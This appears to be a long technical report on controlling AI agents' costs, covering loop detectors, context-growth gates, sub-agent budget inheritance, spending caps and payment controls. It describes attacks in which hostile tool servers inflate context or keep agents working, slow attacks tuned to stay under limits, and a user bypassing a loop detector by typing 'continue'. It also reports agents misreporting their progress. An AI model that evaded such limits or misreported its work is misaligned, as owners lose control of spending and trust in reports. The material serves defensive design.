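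A loop detector that is too sensitive can stop an agent that is still trying different approaches. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a thread on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user describes asking the agent to change what a button did. The button was off the edge of the page, so the agent tried several ways to reach it. Cursor reported a loop and stopped the run. When the user resumed it, Cursor stopped it again, this time with no option to continue.

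Another user in the thread couldn't test a tool server because Cursor treated calls to the server's different tools as a loop. Cursor's staff called this a known issue, especially when agents use a browser. One participant considered the interruptions a useful limit on spending and got past them by typing "continue", which seemed to reset the count.

### Context growth and long chains of calls

A check for sudden growth in the context catches a tool that returns far more text than usual, even if every call is different, but it also flags an agent that opens a long document for a legitimate task. A limit on consecutive tool calls catches an agent that keeps calling tools without returning to the user, but any long task can also trigger it.

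Zhang and colleagues combined both signs with limits on tokens and cost. Before each model call, the host checks four gates, with strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The moderate ones are:

- Size. A prompt may contain at most 20,000 tokens, and all the prompts in a session at most 50,000.
- Growth. A prompt may not grow by more than 10,000 tokens from one call to the next. It also may not grow by more than three times the size of the first prompt, unless the increase is 2,000 tokens or less.
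- Tool calls. The agent may use tools in at most five consecutive turns, with no more than three calls in a turn and 15 in total.
- Cost. The host stops the run once it has cost more than 10 cents.

These settings suit small tasks. The ordinary archive run passes the growth gate, but the size gate would stop it at the fifth call, when its prompt reaches 22,000 tokens.

The researchers applied the gates to recordings of 41 of their earlier multi-turn attacks. All three settings stopped all 41, and the growth gate acted first in 40 of them. When the researchers removed the growth gate, the other gates still stopped every kind of attack, but they stopped most kinds two to four turns later. For those kinds, the amount that got through before the stop rose by a factor of 4 to 15.

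The test for false alarms used 210 harmless scenarios, each run with five combinations of provider and model. The growth gate raised two false alarms in these 1,050 runs, both in sessions whose first prompt was so short that normal growth looked large by comparison. The rate could be much higher elsewhere, because each scenario had at most eight turns and used simulated tool results. A coding agent that opened a single 15,000-token file would set off the gate.

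A simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens per prompt, stopped examples of all six kinds of attack and raised no false alarms. However, it acted at turn 4.67 on average and let through 26.1% of the attack, while a version of the growth gate adjusted to avoid the two false alarms acted at turn 2.33 and let through 5.1%. A host that can tolerate the extra loss may prefer the ceiling because it is easier to understand and set.

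Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on consecutive tool calls on 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, such as reconciling data or reviewing a policy, and it interrupted all of them at the sixth turn. They then tied the limit to context growth, so that a long chain of calls alone would not stop a run. After this change, the limit interrupted none of the workflows, though the cost limit still interrupted seven. Together, the gates still stopped every recorded attack.

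The 60 workflows are a weak test of the new rule because the researchers used them to design it. They later ran 12 different workflows with a higher cost limit, and none of their controls interrupted any workflow.

Most of the evidence on how well the gates work against attacks comes from replaying recordings. A replay shows where a gate would have stopped a particular sequence of calls, but the attacker in a recording can't react to the gate. The researchers also ran 25 live attack sessions. The gates stopped 23 before the next model call, and the provider's limit on request size stopped the other two before the gates did. In a second live setup, the gates stopped all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish. Those tasks had only four steps, so they could not reach the limit of five consecutive turns.

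### Attacks that grow slowly

An attacker who knows the limits can stay just below them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with seven sequences of calls, six designed to avoid the growth gate and one obvious attack for comparison. They ran them all offline against the fixed moderate limits.

One sequence added 9,999 tokens per call, one token less than the growth gate allows in one step. The size gate stopped it on the third call. Four others grew slowly, for example by spreading their calls over several tools or staying close to the limit on consecutive turns, until the tool-call gate stopped them. The last kept its input small and made the model write long replies until the cost gate stopped it. None of the seven sequences cost more than $0.105.

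These results depend on the fixed limit on tool calls, whose cap on consecutive turns interrupted all 60 honest workflows. The researchers report no test of the slow sequences against the version tied to context growth. That version allows chains of calls that add little to the context, so the limits on total calls, tokens or cost would probably have to end the run. Real tasks need totals much higher than 15 calls or 10 cents, and a slow attack could use most of them.

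### Progress that the host can confirm

An agent can vary its calls, avoid errors and keep its context small while achieving nothing. The host can catch this only by checking for changes outside the agent, such as a corrected record or a test that now passes. Chen, Lyu and colleagues compare recent calls, their results and confirmed changes, and interrupt a run when the lack of progress passes a set threshold.

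An agent that reads 40 documents before writing a report may change nothing until the end, so the host can't tell from changes alone whether it is making progress. For such a task the host needs a different measure, perhaps the number of relevant documents found, and someone has to define it in advance.

Asking the agent how much progress it has made is much easier, but this fails in the same way as a watchdog timer that a stuck program keeps resetting. An agent in a loop can keep reporting progress, especially if a hostile tool keeps returning messages that the search is partly complete.

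Even without an attacker, agents' reports of their own progress are unreliable. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents handle simulated customer-service cases and end each message to the customer with a label for the stage they had reached. The researchers then compared the labels with the simulator's records. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. When they were wrong, they usually named a stage they had already passed.

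GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, made a different mistake. Its labels were always correct in the middle of a task, not counting formatting errors. After the task was complete, they were correct only 48% of the time, and otherwise the model reported that work remained. A host that relied on these labels could keep paying for a finished job. Another agent made the opposite error. It declared an internet connection repaired when the speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200, and the run ended.

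Chen, Lyu and colleagues have the host, rather than the agent, decide when a step is complete. The host marks it complete only after checking the business's own records, and it doesn't show the agent the test. A tool return containing the word "completed" doesn't affect the decision. The evidence has to come from somewhere the agent and its tools can't alter, so a coding agent that can edit the tests should not get credit for passing them. The host can also use these checks to decide whether to spend more money on a run.

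### What to do with old tool returns

Loop detection stops a run after it has started to waste money. A host can also make each further call cheaper by changing what it carries forward. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old tool returns, using two model providers and tasks with three tool steps. The host always kept the newest return whole. It either kept the earlier ones whole too, deleted them and left a note of where they came from, or replaced them with short summaries of facts, which it produced by fixed rules without calling a model.

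Keeping everything in context cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives, after discounts for cached text. The gap would probably be wider in longer runs, because old tool returns add to the cost of every later call.

Deletion saved money, but with each provider the agent solved only two of the 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, such as adding up figures from several returns. With the summaries, it solved 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as when the host kept everything.

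Summarising by fixed rules has a security advantage, since there is no extra model call for an attacker's text to influence. But the rules have to identify the facts that matter, which is easy when every tool output has the same fields and much harder when the output is an arbitrary web page.

Deletion did much less harm to coding agents. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. The first replaced all but the last ten tool results with short placeholders and kept the agent's reasoning and actions. The second used summaries written by a model.

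| Model | Old results | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | Kept whole | 53.4% | $1.29 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | Placeholders | 54.8% | $0.61 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | Model-written summaries | 53.8% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Kept whole | 40.4% | $0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Placeholders | 36.4% | $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Model-written summaries | 31.4% | $0.25 |

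Placeholders may have worked so well because a coding agent can usually reopen a file if it needs to. The number of results kept also matters. Keeping ten worked best for the study's main agent but made OpenHands perform much worse. OpenHands needed to keep more results to perform as well with placeholders as with summaries.

With two of the models, runs were about 15% longer with summaries than with placeholders. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost.

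Summarising an agent's history can also cause loops. Chen, Singh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, and had it summarise its history whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens. The share of runs with a loop rose from 29.0% to 57.3%, and the success rate fell from 31.7% to 25.1%. Token use hardly changed, falling from 24,300 to 23,900 per task, because the agent took more steps. Few agents in practical use would summarise so early, but three Gemini models also looped more often after their histories had been summarised.

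Part of the reason is that the agent no longer has a record of what it has done. When researchers removed the most recent call and its result from 300 summarised histories, the agent repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. This is a reason to use placeholders, which remove the bulky result but keep the call. But having a record doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Summaries that listed past actions still led to loops in 52% to 63% of runs.

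Training helped far more. Chen, Singh and colleagues trained the model on pairs from its own runs, each with a repeated call as the bad example and the action that later broke the loop as the good one. This cut the share of runs with a loop to 6.1%. Customers who rent a closed model usually can't do this, but they can still watch for loops after a summary. OpenClaw has a guard for this, on by default. It ends the run if the agent gets the same result from the same call three times after an overfull context has forced OpenClaw to summarise the history.

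Trimming can also cost more than it saves, because changing old text invalidates the cache for everything after it. If the host keeps the archive agent's last ten pages whole and replaces one more page with a placeholder at each call, the provider has to process the ten pages after it again. At Fable 5.2's normal price, those 50,000 tokens cost 40 cents, while even the 200th call costs about 25 cents with the whole history in the cache. Keeping just the newest page whole would bring the cost down to a little over 4 cents a call. If the task needs more than one whole page, the host can leave the history alone for many calls and then trim many pages at once.

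### Who should provide these controls

Tool servers rarely limit resource use. Zhang and colleagues found safeguards in 17 of 95 repositories. Of those 17, nine limited repeated steps or calls, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited the amount of text, and one limited cost. Some had more than one kind, but none had all four.

A keyword search of 3,830 repositories found safeguards in only 1.9%, but it covered just a few files from each and missed 16 of the 17 that a full reading found. The full reading may also have missed some, because operators can set limits when they install a server without putting them in its public code.

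The maintainers of MCP's Python software kit closed the researchers' report. They consider such limits the host's job and pointed out that the kit itself doesn't put tool results back into the model's context.

That leaves the work to every developer who builds a host. The researchers also reported the problem to LangChain and LlamaIndex, which make frameworks for building agents, and both were still reviewing it when the paper appeared. A default limit in a framework would protect users even if the developer had never thought about the problem.

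## Sharing one budget among sub-agents, scheduled runs and purchases

Most agent software has some limit by default, but it usually counts steps instead of money, and the count often resets when one agent starts another. If an agent with a $10 limit starts three sub-agents, each with its own $10 limit, the run can cost $40. A scheduled job that gets a new allowance every morning has the same weakness, and so does a prepaid balance that refills automatically.

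Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a four-agent research system that a team deployed in late 2025. Two of the agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the team found out when a $47,000 bill arrived. The loop cost about $178 an hour, which is low enough to pass many hourly limits, but a budget for the whole run would have stopped it.

### What agent software limits by default

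The table shows the defaults of five systems, taken mainly from LangChain's *recursion_limit*, OpenAI's *Running agents* and *Subagents*, Anthropic's *CLI reference*, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

| System | Default limit | Do sub-agents share it? | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 25 steps per run | Probably not, if each is a separate run | The run ends with an error |
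| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns per run | Depends on how the agent passes on the work | An error, or a final answer from the developer's code |
| Claude Code | None, but the user can set a dollar cap | Yes, for the dollar cap | It refuses new sub-agents and stops background ones |
| Codex | 6 agent threads open at once, 1 level of sub-agents | Yes, for the thread limit | No more sub-agents can start |
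| OpenClaw | 5 active children per agent, 5 levels | No | The agent can't start another child |

A single LangGraph step can include many tool calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer posting as nirgi reported a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed within a limit of 50. Another forum member explained that the run had used only about 33 to 35 steps, because all the tool calls a model requests at once count as one step. By that count, the default limit of 25 allows a simple agent about 12 model calls. An agent that started 20 sub-agents in every round of tool calls could start 220 before reaching that limit.

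When a run reaches the limit, LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* advises developers to look for a loop or, if the program needs more steps, to raise the limit. Its example raises it to 1,000, which would allow about 500 model calls.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, limits the number of turns, with a default of ten according to Tessl's guide. When one agent hands the conversation to another, the same count continues. An agent can also call another agent as a tool. According to OpenAI's *Add docs for customizng agent-as-tool* (2025), developers who want to set a turn limit for an agent called this way should start a separate run, which suggests that the called agent has its own count. If a parent called such an agent in each of its first nine turns, and each call used ten turns, the job would take 100 turns, including the parent's ten, without exceeding any limit.

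Claude Code comes closest to a shared budget, since spending by sub-agents counts towards its dollar cap. The cap works only in print mode, which runs a task without an interactive session. Background agents can't use print mode, so the cap doesn't cover them. The cap also relies on Claude Code's own estimate of the cost, and Anthropic advises leaving a margin because spending can exceed the cap. When a user resumes a conversation, the earlier spending no longer counts. A script that starts a conversation with a $5 cap and resumes it nine times with the same cap could spend about $50.

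Codex's thread limit caps how many agents can be open at once, and its depth limit caps how deeply they can nest. A finished sub-agent makes room for another, so neither setting limits the total number of sub-agents over a long run. *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (Vaughan, 2026) warns that allowing more than one level of nesting multiplies the cost. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.142, released in June 2026, added a proactive mode in which Codex can start sub-agents without a request from the user. The thread and depth limits still apply in that mode.

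OpenClaw's defaults are much looser. Each agent can have five active children, and nesting can go five levels deep, so a full tree has 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents. OpenClaw's limit on children running at once is eight per parent, so it would not reduce that total. Someone who saw only "5" and "5" in the settings might expect about 25 agents. A provider's rate limit would probably slow the tree down long before it was full.

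### Dividing a budget without increasing it

Under budget inheritance, a parent can give a child only money that the parent already holds. It works like this:

1. Before a child starts, the host moves its allowance out of the parent's account. As with a reservation, the check and the transfer have to be a single step.
2. The child reserves and settles its calls against its own allowance. It can pass part of this on to children of its own, but it can't increase it.
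3. When the child has stopped and the host has settled its last call, any unspent money goes back to the parent.

Suppose a company gives an agent $10 to compare three suppliers, and the agent starts a sub-agent for each one. The table shows where the money goes.

| Event | Spent | Parent | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B | Sub-agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | $0 | $10.00 | – | – | – |
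| The parent plans the work | $1.00 | $9.00 | – | – | – |
| The parent funds three sub-agents | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| A finishes after spending 50 cents | $1.50 | $3.50 | – | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| C spends its $3 without finishing | $4.50 | $3.50 | – | $2.00 | $0 |
| The parent gives C another $1.50 | $4.50 | $2.00 | – | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| C finishes after spending $1 of it | $5.50 | $2.50 | – | $2.00 | – |
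| B finishes after spending $1.60 | $7.10 | $2.90 | – | – | – |
| The parent writes its report | $8.00 | $2.00 | – | – | – |

Every row adds up to $10. Sub-agent C needed more than its share, and the money that A didn't use helped pay for the excess.

Ye and Tan suggest several ways to choose the shares. If the parent can estimate how hard each part of the job is, it can divide the money in proportion. With a budget B, a reserve for unexpected costs and a weight w for each child's work, child j gets:

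(B − reserve) × w_j / (sum of all the weights)

In the example, the parent had $9, kept $2 in reserve and split the rest using weights of 2, 2 and 3. If the difficulty is unknown, the parent can give equal shares or let the children request amounts up to a maximum. Ye and Tan typically keep 10% to 15% in reserve. The parent in the example kept more because it still had to write the report.

Giving C the extra $1.50 is the riskiest step. If C had read a hostile web page that kept it working without getting anywhere, it could have repeatedly run out of money and asked for more. The run still couldn't have cost more than $10, but C could have used up the money for the report. A host can prevent this by setting the report's share aside at the start and adding to an allowance only after verified progress.

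The host could instead let all three sub-agents draw on one pool, with a ceiling for each. KeyKOS, an operating system from the 1980s, allowed something similar with nested meters. The host spends less time on transfers this way, and no money sits idle with a slow sub-agent. But if each had a ceiling of $5 and the pool held $7, one faulty sub-agent could leave only $2 for the other two. Separate allowances are safer when the sub-agents read text from strangers.

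A shared budget doesn't limit the number of agents. If an agent's first call costs 2 cents, $10 pays for 500 agents that each make one call and achieve nothing. A host can therefore allocate the right to create agents the same way it allocates money. For example, if a run may create ten sub-agents, and the parent creates three, then lets one of them create two more, the whole run has five left.

Limiting how deeply sub-agents can nest is still useful, because every level adds work. In OpenClaw, each parent combines its children's results before it reports to its own parent, so the owner pays for a model to do that at every level. Cancelling a parent also has to stop everything below it, as it does in OpenClaw, because if the host took back the unspent allowance of a sub-agent that was still running, two agents could spend the same money.

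### Agent contracts

Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit. All eight offered timeouts and a maximum number of iterations, but none had built-in rules that kept the budgets of sub-agents within their parent's. Ye and Tan propose an agent contract, which limits several resources at once and applies the inheritance rule to each. A contract has seven parts:

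C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

The contract specifies the input, the required output, the tools and skills the agent may use, the resource limits, the time allowed, the tests for success and the conditions that end the contract. The resource limits might be 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of work and $5 in other charges. The run stops when the agent reaches any one of these limits, so a monitor can report the highest fraction used of any of them. An agent that has used 40,000 tokens and made 45 outside calls is at 90%, although most of its tokens are left.

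The largest experiment gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents, one writing code and the other testing it. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and could see how much of each was left. Without a contract, it had six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the pair solved 37 problems instead of 42. Ye and Tan note that this drop was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

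The average of 3,461 tokens was far below the 50,000 allowed, so the token limit itself probably stopped few runs. Most of the saving must have come from the lower number of rounds or from telling the agents about their budget. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It used small Gemini models from 2025.

Ye and Tan tested inheritance by running three agents in sequence on 50 research topics. One searched for material, another analysed it and the last wrote a report. They counted no violations because the three allowances never added up to more than the total. But the monitor checks only after each action, and one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the total was 100,000 tokens and the reserve was 15%, the excess of 16,000 would have been slightly more than the 15,000 in reserve.

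In 24 tasks about writing messages in a crisis, contracts reduced token use by 23% with no measurable loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

Ye and Tan also gave 50 logic puzzles to a model under three sets of limits. It solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second timeout, 76% with low reasoning effort and 60 seconds, and 86% with medium effort and 90 seconds. They present this as a tradeoff between resources and quality. Most of the difference may be due to the timeouts, which ended 26%, 14% and 10% of the attempts. If every timeout counted as a failure, the model solved about 95% of the puzzles it finished under the tightest limits and 96% under the loosest. A contract with several limits can therefore fail because of a limit its owner hardly considered.

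### Limits for each run, user and period

A per-run budget ends with the run, so a job that runs every hour with a $2 cap can cost $1,440 in a 30-day month without exceeding the cap. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from AWS, lets developers cap turns and tokens, but the counters reset each time a program calls the agent.

The inheritance rule also works for scheduled runs if the schedule is the parent. Suppose a daily job may spend up to $2 but normally spends 80 cents, or $24 a month. Its owner could give the schedule $30 a month and have each run draw $2 from it and return the unused part. If a fault made every run spend the full $2, the money would run out after 15 days. New jobs that the agent schedules should draw on the same $30.

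A depth limit catches some scheduled loops but not all. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a control for no-code apps. It counts how many times in a row one workflow has scheduled another, and it ends any workflow beyond the maximum the developer sets. This stops a workflow that keeps scheduling itself. But if one workflow schedules 1,000 others directly, each has a depth of one, so the limit doesn't stop them.

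Runs triggered by events are harder to budget for because outsiders can cause the events. Suppose a company's support agent runs whenever an email arrives. The company allows $1 per run, $5 a day per customer, $200 a day for the whole support project and $3,000 a month. The table shows why the company needs all four limits.

| What happens | Limits that would allow it | Limit that stops it |
|---|---|---|
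| One customer sends 1,000 emails | $1 per run | $5 per customer per day |
| An attacker writes from 1,000 addresses | $1 per run, $5 per customer per day | $200 per project per day |
| A fault raises spending to $180 a day | All three of the above | $3,000 per month, on the 17th day |

The governor has to reserve budget for each call under every limit, so a call can run only if it fits within the smallest remaining allowance. The project limit alone would keep the bill down, but one customer could use the whole allowance and leave the others without support.

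The attacker with 1,000 addresses can still use up the day's money by sending 200 expensive emails. The company could reserve $150 of the $200 daily budget for emails from known customers and leave $50 for everyone else. An attack from new addresses would then delay only new customers, including honest ones.

Few products cover all of these levels. Microsoft says TokenOps can set budgets for a run, a type of agent or a group of users. A company that also wants limits for each team or project may have to add a gateway.

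The start of the period also matters. If a $3,000 limit resets at midnight on the first of the month, a runaway job could spend $3,000 the evening before and another $3,000 by morning. A limit on spending over the past 30 days avoids this, but it is harder for people to follow, and after an expensive accident it may block the agent for weeks. Adding a daily limit to the monthly one is simpler.

Large companies have also had trouble with long budget periods. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget within four months. Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps.

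A prepaid wallet normally works as a hard cap, because the agent has to stop when the money is gone. Automatic reloading removes that cap. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, paid for his coding agent from a prepaid wallet that he had set to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty. At the dinner in Lichtenberg's title, he looked at his usage dashboard and found that a weekend of coding had cost him $1,000.

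Jenkins was working with the agent from his phone, so the run was attended. He blamed much of the waste on the agent's mistakes and on conversations that drifted away from what he wanted. Many of his employees had spending limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he did not. His settings fixed the size of each charge at $1,000 but did not limit how many there could be. If the wallet had started with $1,000 and allowed two automatic refills a month, he could have spent at most $3,000 before someone had to approve more.

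### Agents that buy things

An agent that can place orders needs a separate budget for purchases, because a token meter doesn't count them. If the task doesn't require buying anything, the simplest control is to leave payment out of the agent's tools. In Ye and Tan's scheme, an agent whose contract covers only data analysis can't call a payment service even if one is connected.

If an agent has to buy things, its owner can restrict each purchase with a payment mandate, which is a record of what the owner has authorized, such as "one office printer, up to $200, by Friday". A digital signature lets a shop or payment company check that nobody has changed the mandate. The $200 limit is easy to enforce, but deciding whether a product counts as an office printer takes judgement. A mandate that names the exact item is safer, though the owner then has to choose the item first.

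A single-use card has a number that works for one payment, up to a set amount. This protects against both stolen numbers and ordinary errors. If the connection fails after an agent orders a printer, the agent may order it again, but a second payment with the same card number would fail. The card could also block the renewal of a subscription that the agent started by mistake, though the owner might still owe the money under the contract.

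A per-merchant limit lets the agent spend only with certain shops, or only so much with each. It would stop the agent from paying an unknown seller that a hostile web page had directed it to. It protects less on a large marketplace, where thousands of sellers may take payment through the same merchant.

Card payments already have something like reservation and settlement. The shop first asks the bank to hold an amount and collects the money later. The final charge can differ from the held amount because of delivery fees or exchange rates, so the governor should reserve more than the listed price. It should also return the money for a returned item to the budget only when the refund arrives.

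All these controls still need a limit on total spending. An agent with a new $200 card for every order could buy a hundred printers. Similarly, if a person must approve any purchase above $100, an agent could place five orders of $90 without approval. The approval rule should therefore apply to the day's total as well as the next order.

Agent software can already pause for human approval. The OpenAI Agents SDK can hold a tool call until someone approves it, and it notifies the model if the reviewer refuses. In an unattended run, nobody may be there to answer. For such runs, Claude Code has a setting that denies every permission request. Another setting skips the requests, which would be a poor choice for an agent with a payment card. Claude Code also lets developers mark a tool as requiring a person, which prevents an automatic approver from accepting it.

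Approval works only if the owner sees what they are agreeing to. The host should show the seller, the price and any repeat charges taken directly from the order, since a hostile page may have influenced the agent's description. An owner who has to approve 40 small orders a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to let the agent buy cheap, familiar items within a fixed total and ask only about the rest.

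## Choosing the limit: cost control against finished tasks

Every budget needs a limit, whether it covers a run, a sub-agent, a customer or a purchase. Lowering the limit reduces how much a hostile or faulty run can waste, but it also stops some legitimate runs that would have finished. The right limit depends on what legitimate runs cost, what a finished task is worth and how many runs go wrong. All three vary between jobs, so no single limit suits every agent.

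### How much honest runs vary

Among the 500 software problems that Bai and colleagues studied, those that took the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than those that took the fewest. Token use also varied more from run to run on the problems that took more tokens, which made it harder to predict.

Giving harder tasks a higher cap may not fully solve this, because expert estimates of difficulty were only a rough guide to token use. Experts had estimated how long each of the 500 problems would take a professional developer. Ranking the problems by these estimates and by token use gave a correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

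The correlation is weak, but it means that long runs are more often attempts at hard problems. Solving a problem that would take an engineer half a day is usually worth more than solving one that would take ten minutes, so a cap that stops the most expensive runs will tend to stop valuable work.

Trial runs of the same task aren't a reliable guide to the right limit either, because their costs vary so much. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times on two versions of the same code, and warns that a 10% difference between the versions on a single task may be noise. A cap based on two or three trial runs could easily be far too low.

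In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) analysed 600 published coding-agent runs and found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of tool results explained 4%. A turn limit is therefore a fair substitute for a cost limit on coding tasks that are not under attack, but a poor one against a hostile tool, which can make each turn much more expensive.

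### When a higher cap is worth paying for

Let V be the value of a finished task in dollars. If the owner raises the cap slightly, they gain V for each extra run that finishes, but they pay for every run that is still going, including those that never finish. Raising the cap is worthwhile as long as, among the runs still going:

chance of finishing per extra dollar > 1/V

If V is $20, another dollar is worth spending only if it has more than a 5% chance of finishing the task. Money already spent doesn't affect this. A run that has spent $19 on a task worth $20 should get another dollar if that dollar has a 10% chance of finishing the task, because a 10% chance of $20 is worth $2.

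Suppose an owner has records of 1,000 runs, each worth $20 if it finishes. Of these, 700 finish by the time they have spent $1, another 200 by $3 and another 50 by $10. The last 50 never finish.

| Change in the cap | Runs still going | Extra runs that finish | Value gained | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | 1,000 | 700 | $14,000 | $300 to $1,000 |
| $1 to $3 | 300 | 200 | $4,000 | $200 to $600 |
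| $3 to $10 | 100 | 50 | $1,000 | $350 to $700 |

In the last row, the 50 runs that never finish each cost another $7, or $350 in total. The 50 that do finish each cost at most $7 more, which adds at most $350. The owner gains $1,000 for at most $700, so the $10 cap is better than the $3 cap.

Adding 100 attacked runs that never finish raises the cost of the last step by $700, to between $1,050 and $1,400, while its value stays at $1,000. This makes the $3 cap the better choice. Raising the cap from $1 to $3 is still clearly worthwhile, since it costs at most $800 and gains $4,000.

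The attack therefore wastes money on the attacked runs and leaves 50 honest tasks unfinished, because the owner can no longer afford to let them continue. Fewer than 100 attacked runs would be enough to do this. The threshold is between 43 and 93, depending on when the slow honest runs finish. An owner who can separate honest runs from attacked ones, for example by giving known customers their own budget, doesn't have to lower the cap for everyone.

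V should include all the consequences of stopping a run, such as the cost of having a person do the task instead. V is lower if the partial work is useful or the run can resume later.

The rule also needs an upper limit on spending. Few runs reach very high spending, so the owner has little evidence about how likely such runs are to finish, and could misjudge those chances and keep paying for a hopeless run indefinitely. The limit should never exceed what the owner can afford to lose on one run.

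### What extra turns bought in practice

*More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025) provides data for testing the rule. Gao and Peng ran a coding agent with three models on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, first with no turn limit and then with limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the turns each model had used. For Claude 4 Sonnet, those limits were 44, 52 and about 64 turns. In the limited runs, a message after each tool result gave the number of turns left.

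| Turn limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 60 solved, $313 | 26 solved, $51 | 49 solved, $120 |
| 50th percentile | 63 solved, $384 | 52 solved, $82 | 57 solved, $163 |
| 75th percentile | 71 solved, $447 | 65 solved, $129 | 57 solved, $198 |
| No limit | 75 solved, $585 | 63 solved, $408 | 62 solved, $322 |

Without the 75th-percentile limit, Claude solved four more problems for another $138, or about $35 each. Removing the limit would therefore be worthwhile only if a solved problem were worth more than that.

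The lower rows of Claude's results show why an owner should compare several caps. Raising the cap from the 25th to the 50th percentile cost about $24 per extra solution, so an owner with V at $20 might stop at the tightest cap. But the next increase cost only $8 per extra solution. Together, the two increases added 11 solutions at about $12 each.

Without the 75th-percentile limit, Gemini cost roughly three times as much and solved two fewer problems. The limit cut turns by 28% but cost by 68%. Late turns are expensive because their prompts include the whole history, and Google charged twice as much for input when a prompt passed 200,000 tokens.

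The best limit depends on V, although Gao and Peng call the 75th percentile a "sweet spot". Differences of two or three problems out of 100 could be due to chance. All three models date from 2025, so an owner should repeat the comparison with current models and prices before using it to set a limit.

Bai and colleagues found a similar levelling off. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest of four runs to the second cheapest, then stayed about the same. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that agents use some of the extra tokens after they already have a solution that passes. A host that ran the tests itself could end those runs at that point without losing anything.

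Such comparisons don't prove that stopping expensive runs is harmless. A run may be expensive because it went wrong early or because it hit a real difficulty that took many turns to overcome. The overall success rate combines both kinds.

### Setting caps from past runs

Many owners won't have a good estimate of V or of the chance of finishing. A simpler method is to record what honest runs cost and set the cap near the top of that range. In the 1,000-run example, 900 of the 950 runs that finished cost $3 or less, so the 95th percentile cost of finished runs is probably a little above $3.

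Chen and colleagues set the token budget for each step of a task this way in Bounded Autonomy:

1. They run the agent on honest training tasks and work out how many tokens each step would have needed. This has to cover the largest reservation as well as the tokens the step actually used.
2. For each task, they take the most demanding step. Otherwise a task with many steps would have many chances to hit a limit.
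3. They take the 95th percentile of these figures.
4. They split the tasks into five groups and check how well a figure based on four groups covers the fifth. They then adjust the budget using the upper end of the errors.
5. They add 2%. If the step's first call needs a larger reservation than the calculated figure, they start from that reservation instead.

If the 95th percentile were 100,000 tokens and the adjustment another 20,000, each step would get 122,400 tokens. Chen and colleagues fit a separate figure for each model and each of five kinds of customer-service work.

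Without an attack, these budgets and the system's other controls did little harm to the overall success rate, which stayed at 76% with Qwen3.8-Flash and rose from 83% to 86% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The results varied more by type of task. With Qwen, success rose by 10 percentage points on airline tasks and fell by 5 on retail tasks. With DeepSeek, it fell by 5 points on airline tasks and rose by 7 on retail tasks. The test had only 20 airline tasks, so 5 points there is a single task. Even when the average is unchanged, a limit may have interrupted some honest runs, because gains on some tasks can hide losses on others.

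Small samples also make the calculation less reliable. The airline budget came from 23 training tasks, and with so few, step 4 uses the single largest error, so one unusual run can change the budget a lot. At these settings the adjustment needs at least 19 tasks, and one of the five kinds of work had only three.

Chen and colleagues don't guarantee that the budget will cover a given share of future runs. The budget reflects the tasks, model and tools in the training data, and the host won't run with a configuration it hasn't checked. This check catches a change of model but not a change in what customers ask for. If an airline changes its refund rules and each case then takes twice as many steps, legitimate runs may start to hit a limit that used to be generous.

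According to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs using the same model. A cap that fits one program may therefore be much too tight for another.

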